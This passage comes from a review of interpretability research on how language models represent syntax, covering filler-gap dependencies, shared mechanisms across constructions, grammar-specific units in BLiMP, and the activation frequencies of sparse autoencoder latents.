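In "I wonder what the lion ate", the sentence can end after "ate", because "what" already serves as the object. In "I wonder if the lion ate", an object such as "it" can follow. The words "the lion ate" are the same in both, so the model can make the right prediction only if the activation at "ate" carries information about the filler. ("Ate" can also do without an object, so experimenters prefer verbs like "devoured", which need one.)

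A model also has to keep track of a subject's number until it reaches the verb, but a filler requires it to remember more. The filler affects whether a word should be missing, not which form a word takes. The model may have to remember the filler across another clause, as in "I wonder what the nurse said that the lion ate". After matching the filler with a gap, the model should normally stop expecting another gap.

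### The two-by-two surprisal test

Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, tested for this memory with sets of four sentences. The surprisals below are invented to show the calculation.

| | Filler | Gap | Sentence | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | no | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | 12 |
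| b | yes | no | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | 15 |
| c | no | yes | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. | 16 |
| d | yes | yes | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. | 11 |

Only a and d are grammatical. The measure is

licensing interaction = (S(b) − S(a)) − (S(d) − S(c))

which here is 3 − (−5) = 8 bits. The subtraction removes effects that have nothing to do with the link between filler and gap. If "what" simply added 2 bits to every sentence and a missing object added 4, the surprisals would be 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the interaction would be zero.

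The researchers tested two recurrent networks, one trained on about a billion words and the other on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. Lakretz and colleagues later found number units in the second network. Both networks showed a positive interaction for gaps in subject position, in object position and after a preposition. A second gap weakened the interaction, but up to 12 extra words between the filler and the gap hardly affected it. A model that counts five-word sequences showed an interaction of exactly zero.

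A gap inside certain structures, called islands, cannot connect to a filler outside them. An example is the "whether" clause in "I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured at the party". The interaction was smaller in several kinds of island, but neither network learned the restriction on gaps inside a subject, as in "I know who the painting by fetched a high price".

A filler can reduce surprise at a gap and increase surprise at an object, and a large interaction can come almost entirely from one of these effects. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019) therefore reported the two effects separately in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*. They also found that expectations for a gap fell inside two kinds of island and only partly recovered afterwards.

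Newer models are sensitive to finer differences. People readily accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but not "I know what she hates art and loves", although both have a gap in only one of two verb phrases joined by "and". *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared human ratings of 33 such verb phrases with the licensing interactions of 25 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

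### Transfer between seven constructions

Many linguistic theories treat questions, relative clauses and several other constructions as instances of one dependency, but a model could get all of them right with a separate mechanism for each. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters use a shared mechanism. The last column gives the number of examples they found in a collection of 16,622 English sentences.

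| Construction | With filler | Without filler | Next word | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | . / him | 308 for both embedded types |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | . / him | |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | ? / him | 82 |
| Restrictive relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him | 504 |
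| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | . / the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | . / the boy | 6 |

They used distributed alignment search to learn one direction for each layer and each word from the filler onwards. Changing the value along this direction switches the model's prediction between the two continuations. They learned directions from one construction, or from all but one, and tested them on the others. If clefts and questions share a feature, a direction learned from clefts should also control whether the model expects "him" after "I know that the man liked". They measured the effect by the same shift in log odds that Arora and colleagues used in *CausalGym*, taken at the layer where it was largest.

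The directions transferred to constructions left out of training. At every word of the single-clause sentences, they had a significantly larger effect on these constructions than on either of two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other contrasted verbs that take no object, such as "ran", with verbs that need one, such as "liked", so the next word was again "." or "him" but there was no filler. This second control is informative mainly at the verb, where a direction that only represented "no object follows" should have had an equally large effect. At earlier words, the control sentences do not yet differ in any relevant way, so a small effect there was almost guaranteed.

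Transfer was stronger when the fillers matched in animacy, with both referring to people ("who") or both to things ("what"). In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average effect at the verb was about 9.1. Matching animacy added about 4.3 in a regression, while including the tested construction in training added only about 0.5, which was not significant. The shared feature therefore seems to carry some information about the kind of filler. However, in most constructions the alternative continuation also changed with animacy, from "him" to "it". A direction that suppresses "him" might suppress "it" less well, which could explain part of the difference at the verb. This cannot easily explain the difference at the filler, where matching added about 2.2, unless the edit there was also fitted to the later pronoun.

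Embedded questions and restrictive relative clauses, the most frequent constructions in the table, gained the least from directions learned on other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that these two occur often enough for a model to develop robust mechanisms for them, while its handling of rare constructions relies on mechanisms for similar, common ones. Consistent with this, rarer constructions tended to gain more from transfer, and directions learned on frequent constructions tended, more weakly, to help other constructions more.

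The two exceptions were topicalisation, which is rare but received little transfer from other constructions, and relative clauses, which are the most frequent but transferred little to others. The researchers point out that both differ from most other constructions, since topicalisation has a full phrase as its filler and a relative clause depends on a noun. This explanation is plausible, and matching what the clause depends on did increase transfer at every word. But the pattern is based on seven constructions, and the researchers explained the exceptions after seeing the results.

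The last experiment applied directions from single-clause sentences to longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to "nurse", before anything in the sentence shows that a second clause will follow. Their effect collapsed at "said", then slowly recovered and was clearly above the controls at "liked". Boguraev and colleagues conclude that transfer across clauses is weak. One possible reason is that the directions for verbs came only from sentences in which the gap followed immediately. At "said", the model has to retain the filler for a gap that comes later, and it may encode a later gap differently from an immediate one.

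### The route from filler to gap

Distributed alignment search learns its directions from examples and can overfit to them. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, learned directions from six of the seven constructions and tested them on the seventh, embedded questions with "know". One test set shared its vocabulary with the training sentences, while the other used different words and a different template. The directions failed to generalise to the second set, but it's unclear whether the new words or the new template were responsible.

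Activation patching requires no training, and its results were stable across the same two test sets. Kumon and Yanaka applied it to the same seven constructions, mainly in Pythia-1B. MLPs in the early layers process the filler. A few attention heads then carry the information to the verb, most clearly three heads in the eighth and tenth of the model's 16 layers, and later MLPs turn that information into a prediction. The heads were largely the same for all seven constructions, but not for a control task in which the model had to recall a capital city's country. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a localised mechanism shared across the constructions.

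This supports the 2025 result without depending on learned directions. By itself it would be weaker evidence for a shared feature, because the same head could carry information that is encoded differently in each construction. The transfer of directions is evidence against that possibility, so the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

The three heads also affect constructions without fillers. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by up to 1.5, Pythia-1B generally did better on BLiMP's filler-gap sets, unless its score was already near the maximum. It also improved on reflexive pronouns and on agreement across distracting nouns. The heads may carry several kinds of long-distance grammatical information.

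Boguraev and Mahowald used learned directions to study sentences that block the dependency. In GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B, they took directions from ordinary embedded questions and applied them to the sentences with "and". The effect was larger for verb phrases in which the model accepted a gap more readily. This suggests that the usual mechanism also handles these sentences but is partly blocked in the unacceptable ones. They then learned another set of directions that separate acceptable from unacceptable examples. Where other verb phrases fell along these directions tracked how strongly the model linked filler and gap, so the blocking seems to vary in degree.

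### Why retraining suggests less sharing

Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, reached the opposite conclusion about shared structure. They retrained the smaller of the two recurrent networks from 2018 after adding 864 sentences to its training text. Half were clefts, such as "It is these snacks that Mary bought today", and half were similar sentences without a filler or gap. In another run, they added examples of topicalisation instead. If the network treats filler-gap dependencies as one class, training on one construction should improve its performance on others.

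The table shows the interaction between filler and gap in the regressions. The calculation reverses the sign, so a negative number means the network links the filler and the gap.

| Construction | Original network | Clefts added | Topicalisation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | −0.91 | −0.95 | −1.13 |
| Cleft | −0.95 | −1.02 | −0.61 |
| "These snacks are tough to buy here" | −1.89 | −1.88 | −1.87 |
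| Topicalisation, compared with sentences that begin with a phrase like "In fact" | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Training on extra clefts did not help the network with topicalisation, and it made the network worse at recognising islands in sentences with "tough". Even training directly on topicalisation taught the network only that a gap needs a filler, not that a filler needs a gap. It still gave "the cheese" a higher probability in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week". Howitt and colleagues conclude that networks learn each construction separately.

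The experiment was unlikely to produce a different result. Three of the four constructions already had the right sign, so among simple sentences only topicalisation could go from failure to success. The added sentences also made up only about one in 3,500 training sentences.

The two studies also tested very different models. The Pythia models are much larger than the recurrent network and were trained on far more text. Howitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 behaved much like the recurrent network on their sentences, but they did not retrain it with extra clefts, so their study does not show whether this would have helped a transformer.

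Retraining and intervention test different things. A network with one direction that represents "a gap is still to come" must still learn which phrases activate that direction. Clefts provide no evidence that the fronted noun in "The snacks, Mary bought" does so, so the network could fail on topicalisation even if both constructions share a mechanism later in the network. Conversely, a network could learn each construction from its own examples and still use the same direction for all of them.

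An intervention can also have a strong effect where the model's own predictions are poor, as Arora and colleagues' result for "ever" and "never" showed. Surprisal is better evidence of what a model does without intervention. Topicalisation differed from the other constructions under both methods, which suggests that the disagreement is partly about what counts as shared and what counts as separate.

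### Learning from a child's amount of text

Desai and Nair studied how much text a shared feature requires, using a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, trained on the BabyLM corpus. The corpus contains about 100 million words of transcribed speech, subtitles, simplified encyclopedia articles and similar text, roughly as many words as an English-speaking child encounters by the age of 12. They applied distributed alignment search to 19 checkpoints, using main-clause questions, which are common, and topicalisation, which is rare.

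The effect was about 0.8 after one million tokens and about 3 after ten million. It passed 8, which Desai and Nair regard as strong, only after about 50 million. These are the averages at 100 million tokens:

| Direction learned from | Tested on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalisation | Topicalisation | 9.79 |
| Topicalisation | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalisation | 6.21 |

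When applied to questions, directions from topicalisation kept 74% of the effect of questions' own directions. Directions from questions kept 63% when applied to topicalisation. The model therefore seems to have a partly shared feature, and matching animacy again strengthened the transfer. Topicalisation transferred better than questions, although Desai and Nair had expected the reverse because questions are more frequent. It is unclear whether this difference lasts when training continues on the same corpus, since it disappears according to the paper's text but persists according to one of its captions.

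The sizes of the early effects are hard to interpret because Desai and Nair compared them with Arora and colleagues' figures for Pythia instead of running a control task on their own model. An effect of 3 could come from a weak filler feature or from the search itself. Desai and Nair also mention punctuation as a possible confound, since the predicted word was always a question mark or a full stop. Transfer between the constructions shows that the direction isn't tied to one of these marks, but it could still represent the end of the sentence.

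Children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months, and the BabyLM organisers equate ten million words with the input of a child aged two to five. Desai and Nair infer that models of human learning need built-in biases specific to language. Their results show that this model needed more words than a young child receives to develop a strong effect. Their inference about human learning is less secure, because it relies on comparing the size of an effect inside the model with children's behaviour, and because children learn from speech, surroundings and other people as well as from words.

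### Yes/no questions

Yes/no questions such as "Can the dog that is barking swim?" displace an auxiliary instead of an object, and the difficulty is choosing which auxiliary to move. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) tested this by building six questions from each statement. Each question begins with a copy of either the statement's first auxiliary or its main clause's auxiliary, then repeats the statement without the first auxiliary, without the main clause's auxiliary, or with both. This distinguishes a model that follows the wrong rule from one that chooses the right auxiliary but also leaves it in its original position, as in "Can the dog that is barking can swim?"

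In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on text like that available to children. In one version, they removed the questions that directly contradict the "first auxiliary" rule, which forms a question by moving the sentence's first auxiliary to the front. These questions make up about 0.2% of sentences. The models had to prefer questions like "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" to "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" The table gives the percentage of correct choices for transformers and for a model that counts five-word sequences. Guessing would give 50%.

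| Training text | Transformer | Five-word model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 55.7 | 60.7 |
| 10 million words, direct evidence kept | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| 50 million words, direct evidence removed | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| 50 million words, direct evidence kept | 54.1 | 50.1 |
| 100 million words | 51.9 | 57.5 |
| 100 million words of Wikipedia | 60.4 | 47.0 |

Yang and colleagues take the above-chance scores as evidence that transformers can learn structural rules from indirect evidence. This is doubtful for yes/no questions, because the five-word model did better than the transformers at every size without direct evidence, and also on the 100 million words of text like that available to children. The five-word model may have benefited from local errors, such as "the boy see" in the example. Children consistently choose the right auxiliary from about age four and a half.

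Models trained on more text have no such difficulty. GPT-2 scored 78.7% on these questions, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the benchmark. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 rated such questions with 100% accuracy in both English and Norwegian. These tests measure only outputs, so they do not show whether a model finds the main auxiliary using the heads that carry fillers or in some other way.

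### Is there a feature for "this is a question"?

None of these studies isolates a feature specific to questions. The direction that Boguraev and colleagues found also works for clefts and relative clauses, which are not questions, so it is better described as a feature for a pending gap.

*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (Kokot and Poelman, 2025) is closer to the topic, but it compares yes/no questions with questions that contain words like "what". Kokot and Poelman trained probes on the multilingual model Glot500-m. In English, the best probe reached 97.3%, compared with 83.6% for a linear classifier that used only the frequencies of word pieces. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about chance. In Arabic, which can mark yes/no questions with a special word, a classifier based on frequencies reached 97.4% and the best probe only 85.7%. The English result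 shows that the activations contain more information than a list of words. But every sentence was a question, so the probes were not trained to detect what questions have in common.

Kumon and Yanaka provide some indirect evidence from the word "any", which can appear in questions such as "Has the actor sold any", and also after negation, "if", "only" and several other expressions. They tested eight contexts, including direct and embedded yes/no questions, and found no mechanism shared by all eight. This counts against a single general feature for where "any" is allowed, but the two kinds of question could still share a feature.

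A better test would use sentences in which the usual signs of a question come apart:

| Sentence | Contains a question | Question word | Auxiliary before subject | Gap | Question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the lion sleep? | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| What did the lion eat? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| I wonder what the lion ate. | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| What the lion ate was a gazelle. | no | yes | no | yes | no |
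| Never did the lion sleep. | no | no | yes | no | no |

No single sign separates the first three sentences from the last two. A probe could still combine several signs, so it would need to succeed on kinds of question absent from its training set. Changing the model's activations along the direction the probe found should then make a question mark more likely after "the lion slept" without making a gap more likely.

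## How specific or general the features of trained models are

Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied all twelve of BLiMP's categories, which include subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies. In seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, the newest from 2025, they located the units that respond most to each of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs. They then counted how many of these units the sets share. If models handle grammar with general features, the same units should turn up for many different rules.

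### Locating units for one rule

The method comes from neuroscience. To find brain regions that process faces, researchers compare responses to faces with responses to other objects. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. They recorded every unit of the residual stream at the last token of each sentence, took the absolute values, and computed Welch's t-statistic for each unit:

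t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation over the n₁ grammatical sentences, and m₂, s₂ and n₂ are the same for the ungrammatical ones. If a unit averages 1.2 on the grammatical sentences and 1.0 on the ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, then 1,000 sentences of each kind give t = 8.9. The 1% of units with the highest scores (768 units in GPT-2 XL) count as responsive to the rule.

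Because the method compares absolute values, it can miss informative units. A unit that was always close to 2 in grammatical sentences and close to −2 in ungrammatical ones would score about zero, although it separates them perfectly. The method also uses only the last token, which in BLiMP is a punctuation mark, so it finds units that respond to an error once the sentence is over. These may not be the units that matched the verb to its subject.

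To check that the lists are stable, the researchers split each set of 1,000 pairs in half and located units in each half. The two lists shared between 63.0% and 95.5% of their units, compared with 1% expected by chance. When they repeated the test with only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled ungrammatical, the overlap fell to 1.03%. The method therefore doesn't just pick units with unusually large or variable activations.

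The same control doesn't rule out BLiMP's templates as an explanation for the result, though Kryvosheieva and colleagues take it as evidence against them. Both halves of a real set share a template and a vocabulary, so any regular difference in wording between the correct and incorrect sentences would appear in both halves, but random labels would hide it. A comparison with three other collections of sentence pairs is better evidence. For subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, the units found with BLiMP overlapped with those from the other collections significantly more than expected by chance.

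### Removing the located units

The researchers next removed the located units and measured accuracy on the half of the pairs they had not used to find them. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Share of units removed | Replacement value | Located units | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
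| 1% | average activation | 7.88 | 5.82 |

The located units clearly matter more than random ones when 0.5% or 1% of units are set to zero. At 5% the difference nearly disappears, probably because losing any 5% of the residual stream does so much damage. The last row adds little. Its replacement value is a single average over all units and layers, not each unit's own average. The single average is close to zero in five of the seven models, so for those models the experiment is almost the same as the one in the second row.

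The models also differ widely. Removing 1% of units caused a drop of 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.7 in Mistral-7B, but only 0.8 in DeepSeek-7B. The average drop without Gemma and Mistral is 3.9 points. Rules with more stable lists did not show larger effects, so stability may not be a sign of importance.

The researchers tested each ablation only on the rule they had used to choose the units. The drops in performance are therefore evidence that the units matter for that rule, but not that they matter only for that rule.

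### How many units the rules share

The 67 sets form 2,211 pairs. The largest overlap, 86.05%, is between two sets on determiner-noun agreement that differ only in whether the noun or the determiner changes. Other pairs barely overlap. One set on subject-verb agreement and one on islands overlap by 0.05%, less than chance. No unit in any model appears on all 67 lists, though one unit in Gemma appears on 52. The table gives the averages that Kryvosheieva and colleagues report for BLiMP's categories, in percent.

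| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 68.9 | 10.1 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Anaphor agreement | 23.1 | 7.8 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| Filler-gap | 13.2 | 5.2 |
| Control and raising ("want to", "seem to") | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Argument structure (which phrases a verb needs) | 12.6 | 7.3 |
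| Words like "any" and "ever" | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Islands | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Binding (what "himself" can refer to) | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Quantifiers | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Irregular forms | 4.3 | 5.7 |

Only the three kinds of agreement stand out for how many units their test sets share. Within quantifiers and within irregular forms, the sets share fewer units with one another than with sets from other categories, even though each set has a stable list of units. BLiMP's design could explain part of this contrast, since its sets on determiner-noun agreement are close variants of one another, while its sets on quantifiers test quite different restrictions.

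This objection is weaker for overlap between different kinds of agreement, because their sentences are less alike. A set from one agreement category shares 15.3 to 23.2% of its units with sets from another agreement category, but only 5.7 to 8.2% with sets for other rules. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models, but that the models have no general units for syntax as a whole.

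One control experiment suggests that some of the shared agreement units may respond to unexpected words in general rather than to agreement. The researchers replaced a noun or a verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no grammatical rule, and located the units that responded to the replacement. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, which is more than the overlap for most other grammatical rules and not much less than the lowest overlap between two different kinds of agreement.

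A short list of units can miss a shared feature that is spread thinly across many units. This may explain why BLiMP's filler-gap sets have only 13.2% of their units in common despite the evidence for a shared filler-gap mechanism, and it weakens the conclusion that models lack general syntactic units. Suppose that a model has 1,000 equally noisy units, and that breaking rule A changes every unit by 0.1 and ten of them by another 0.5. Breaking rule B also changes every unit by 0.1, but the additional 0.5 is in ten different units. The top 1% for each rule consists of its own ten units, so the lists don't overlap, even though the shared change has a length of √(1000 × 0.1²), or 3.2, and the change specific to each rule has a length of only √(10 × 0.5²), or 1.6. Low overlap is therefore only weak evidence against sharing, although high overlap is good evidence for it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues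 acknowledge that their method may overlook distributed representations.

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compares grammars based on sentence structure with grammars based on word order, and finds that models process the two with largely separate components. The components for structure-based grammars also did not depend on meaning. Models could therefore have components that handle structure-based rules in general, as well as individual units that respond most to violations of particular rules.

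In a separate search of attention and MLP outputs, agreement mostly involved MLP units, while filler-gap dependencies, binding and words like "any" mostly involved attention units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues suggest that MLPs handle local links and attention handles long-distance ones. This is doubtful as a general rule, because in the circuits for subject-verb agreement, an attention head has to carry the subject's number to the verb. A search at the final punctuation mark would miss that step.

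### Agreement units in other languages

The same procedure gave similar results for Gemma on 45 sets of sentence pairs in Russian and 38 in Chinese. Lists from two halves of a set shared an average of 66.0% of their units in Russian, 81.6% in Chinese and 82.5% in English. Some, but not all, kinds of agreement were again among the categories with the most internal overlap.

The model shares far fewer units across languages. The Russian and English agreement sets had 10.0% of their units in common, and the Chinese and English sets had 2.2%, only slightly above the 1% expected by chance. The low figure for Chinese isn't surprising. Chinese verbs don't change with their subjects, so the Chinese sets instead test pronouns and classifiers, the small words that go between a number and a noun and depend on properties such as the shape of the object.

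A fairer comparison uses one rule, subject-verb agreement in number, in 90 languages. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 71.8% of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. The researchers compared 1,586 pairs among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions and found more overlap between languages with similar syntax. They infer that the model's organisation reflects grammatical similarity. But languages with similar grammar are often related, so they also tend to share word forms and scripts, which could produce the same pattern.

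### Selective units and when they appear

A unit on the list for one rule may also be on the lists for many others, so being listed does not make it selective. In 2025, Xufeng Duan and colleagues proposed the Syntactic Sensitivity Index to measure selectivity. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe it as measuring how strongly the size of a unit's activation separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one rule, relative to other rules. A unit that reacts about equally to every kind of error would have large t-statistics but a low index. Duan and colleagues followed highly selective units through training and found that removing them made the model worse at predicting grammatical sentences.

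*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports when a related group of units emerges during training. These units, called Wasserstein neurons, have values whose distribution is far from a bell curve. Their distance from the bell curve rose sharply in the first 25,000 training steps, or about 50 billion tokens, and by then the most extreme units already stood out. These units also changed faster than others early in training and then stabilized. Across checkpoints, their distance from the bell curve rose together with the model's accuracy on grammatical tests.

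The paper notes that this correlation could reflect the model's general capacity instead of syntax. Many things improve early in training, so two rising curves are weak evidence of a connection. Good grammatical behaviour can also appear much earlier. Pythia-1B, for example, had nearly mastered Yao and colleagues' agreement test by step 2,000.

### How often features are active

So far, a specific feature has meant one that serves few rules. A feature can also be specific in the sense that it is active on little text, which is easier to measure for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A latent's activation frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. If an autoencoder has F latents and k of them are active on an average token, the frequencies add up to k, so the average frequency is k/F. Researchers choose both F and k, so they already know the average and only have to measure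 how unequal the frequencies are.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. They increased k in proportion, from 64 to 256, so the average frequency was 0.39% in all three. They then ranked the latents from the most to the least frequent and fitted a power law:

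p(r) = C / r^α

where p(r) is the frequency of the latent with rank r. The exponent α was between 1.00 and 1.20, and the curve explained 87 to 89% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. The rarest latents were even rarer than the curve predicts. Peter and Søgaard counted activations on only 100,000 tokens, however, and a latent with a frequency of 0.001% would be active about once in such a sample, so the far end of the curve is uncertain.

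Ayonrinde (2024) had already found a similar curve in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, with an exponent of about 1.0 for activations from GPT-2 Small. The fit replaces the rank r with r + 6.8, which flattens the curve for the most frequent latents. The top latent is then about 2.2 times as frequent as the tenth, compared with ten times under a pure power law with an exponent of 1. The rarest latents also fell below this curve.

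Suppose, for example, there are 10,000 latents and the latent of rank r is active on a fraction 0.1/r of tokens.

| Frequency | Number of latents | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 10 | 29.9% |
| Between 0.01% and 1% | 989 | 46.5% |
| At most 0.01% | 9,001 | 23.5% |

Each specific latent (bottom row) is rarer in text than any general latent (top row), but the specific latents outnumber the general ones by 900 to 1. A latent picked at random from the dictionary is therefore almost certain to be specific. But a latent picked from those active on a random token is slightly more likely to be one of the ten general latents than one of the 9,001 specific ones. A steeper curve makes the imbalance in numbers larger. With an exponent of 1.2, only six latents are active on at least 1% of tokens, and 9,684 are active on at most 0.01%.

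That specific features are individually rarer in text is partly a matter of logic. Suppose that feature A is active only where feature B is active, as "irregular plural noun" is active only where "plural noun" is. Then

P(A) = P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

This holds in any network, including one with random weights, so finding that A is rarer than B is not evidence of what the model has learned. If B divides into n separate subtypes, each with its own feature, those n features are on average n times rarer than B, with an average frequency of P(B)/n.

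Latents don't always follow this rule, because of feature absorption. Suppose that determiners make up 10% of tokens and "the" makes up 6%. If one latent responds to "the" and the latent for determiners responds only to the others, their frequencies are 6% and 4%, so the more specific latent is more frequent. The rule still holds for the properties "determiner" and "the", but the determiner latent no longer matches its property.

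The shape of the distribution also depends partly on the autoencoder's design. Ayonrinde built an autoencoder in which every latent must be active on a fixed number of tokens in each batch. In one version the number was the same for every latent, and in another the numbers followed the power law described above. The designer therefore sets how often each latent is active, regardless of what the language model represents.

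### Latents that are active on much of the text

Some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers call them dense, and many had suspected that they were by-products of training the autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The activations themselves must therefore contain something that varies on much of the text.

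Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. Sun and colleagues scored each pair of latents by multiplying the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions. Opposite latents score near 1 because both similarities are near −1. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens had a partner with a score above 0.9. Counting latents therefore counts many of the most general features twice.

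Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. The main kinds they identified were:

| Kind | What the latents track | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Early layers for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for texts |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | Early layers |
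| Context-binding | The current topic of a text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how confident the prediction is | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |

Only the meaningful-word latents concern grammar in the usual sense. Sun and colleagues used about 200,000 tokens of annotated English to test how well a word's part of speech predicts whether a latent is active. For many dense latents, whether a word belonged to the broad class of meaningful words predicted activity with a score of about 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5. Single parts of speech, such as verbs, mostly predicted activity less well. The most general grammatical distinction among these latents is thus coarser than linguists' parts of speech, and the evidence for it is correlational.

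Some other dense latents, called nullspace latents, point in directions that have little direct effect on the scores of individual tokens. But removing certain pairs of them changed the entropy of the predictions (how evenly the probability is spread over tokens) much more than removing random latents did. For one pair, the effect shrank when the researchers held fixed the factor by which the model rescales its activations before the output, so the model seems to use the pair's direction to adjust its confidence through the rescaling. Removing other nullspace latents had hardly any effect.

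The context-binding latents are general in that they are active on much text, but their content appears specific to each text. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the activations towards one latent or the other and had a language model judge which of the two the continuation resembled. With examples from the same text, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5% of cases for the best pairs. With examples from other texts, it was undecided in 53 to 80%. The researchers could not rule out that the latents represent a constant property that is hard to describe.

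### Latents for single words

At the other extreme, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million latents from six models for those that respond to one word. They looked at the 20 tokens in each latent's record of strongest activations and calculated

gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activation values. They also calculated purity, the share of the 20 places taken by the same word. A latent with top values of 10 and 6, and with 14 places taken by one word, has a gap of 0.4 and a purity of 0.7. To qualify, a latent needed a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6 and a complete word as its top token.

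In GPT-2 Small, 364 of 294,912 latents qualified, or 0.12%, and 331 of those were in the earliest layer. (Cho and colleagues give 1.48% because they divide the number of qualifying latents in all 12 layers by the total number of latents in one layer.) The count depends heavily on the definition. Removing the requirement of a complete word raises it to 4,227, and also lowering the thresholds slightly raises it to 7,171, about 20 times the original number.

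"Single-token" is also a loose name, because the researchers counted different forms of a word together. The latent for "follow" also responds to "follows", "followed" and "following", so it is closer to a lexeme latent. Eight examples from GPT-2 were active on 0.009% to 0.024% of tokens, near the bottom of the scale in the invented distribution above. In the earliest layer, two thirds of the words with their own latent ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency. Only 5.7% were among the 1,000 most common, which include most function words. Cho and colleagues suggest that words in the middle range are common enough to get a latent but depend less on context than function words do.

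They then removed single-word latents, this time defined by how closely a latent's direction matches a word's initial vector, and measured the change in the model's score for that word. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, the score fell more than it did after removing comparable random latents. In Gemma-2-2B, the average fall grew from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers, which lowers a word's odds by about 2%, to 0.26 in the last quarter, which lowers them by about 23%.

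For most words the effects are small, although Cho and colleagues describe the latents as causally necessary. The score changed by more than 0.1 for only 13% of the latents for ordinary nouns, 38% for function words and 58% for numbers. The measure is also narrow, because it covers only whether the word just read comes next again. When the latent for "triangle" is active, the model has just read "triangle", and the score is for "triangle" as the next word. The latent could be necessary for predicting "has three sides" without this test showing it.

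The score might also fall for a simpler reason. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same vectors for input and output words, so subtracting a direction close to a word's vector tends to lower that word's score directly. Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing the latents with others that matched a word's vector equally well. The difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested, so this arithmetic doesn't explain the whole effect.

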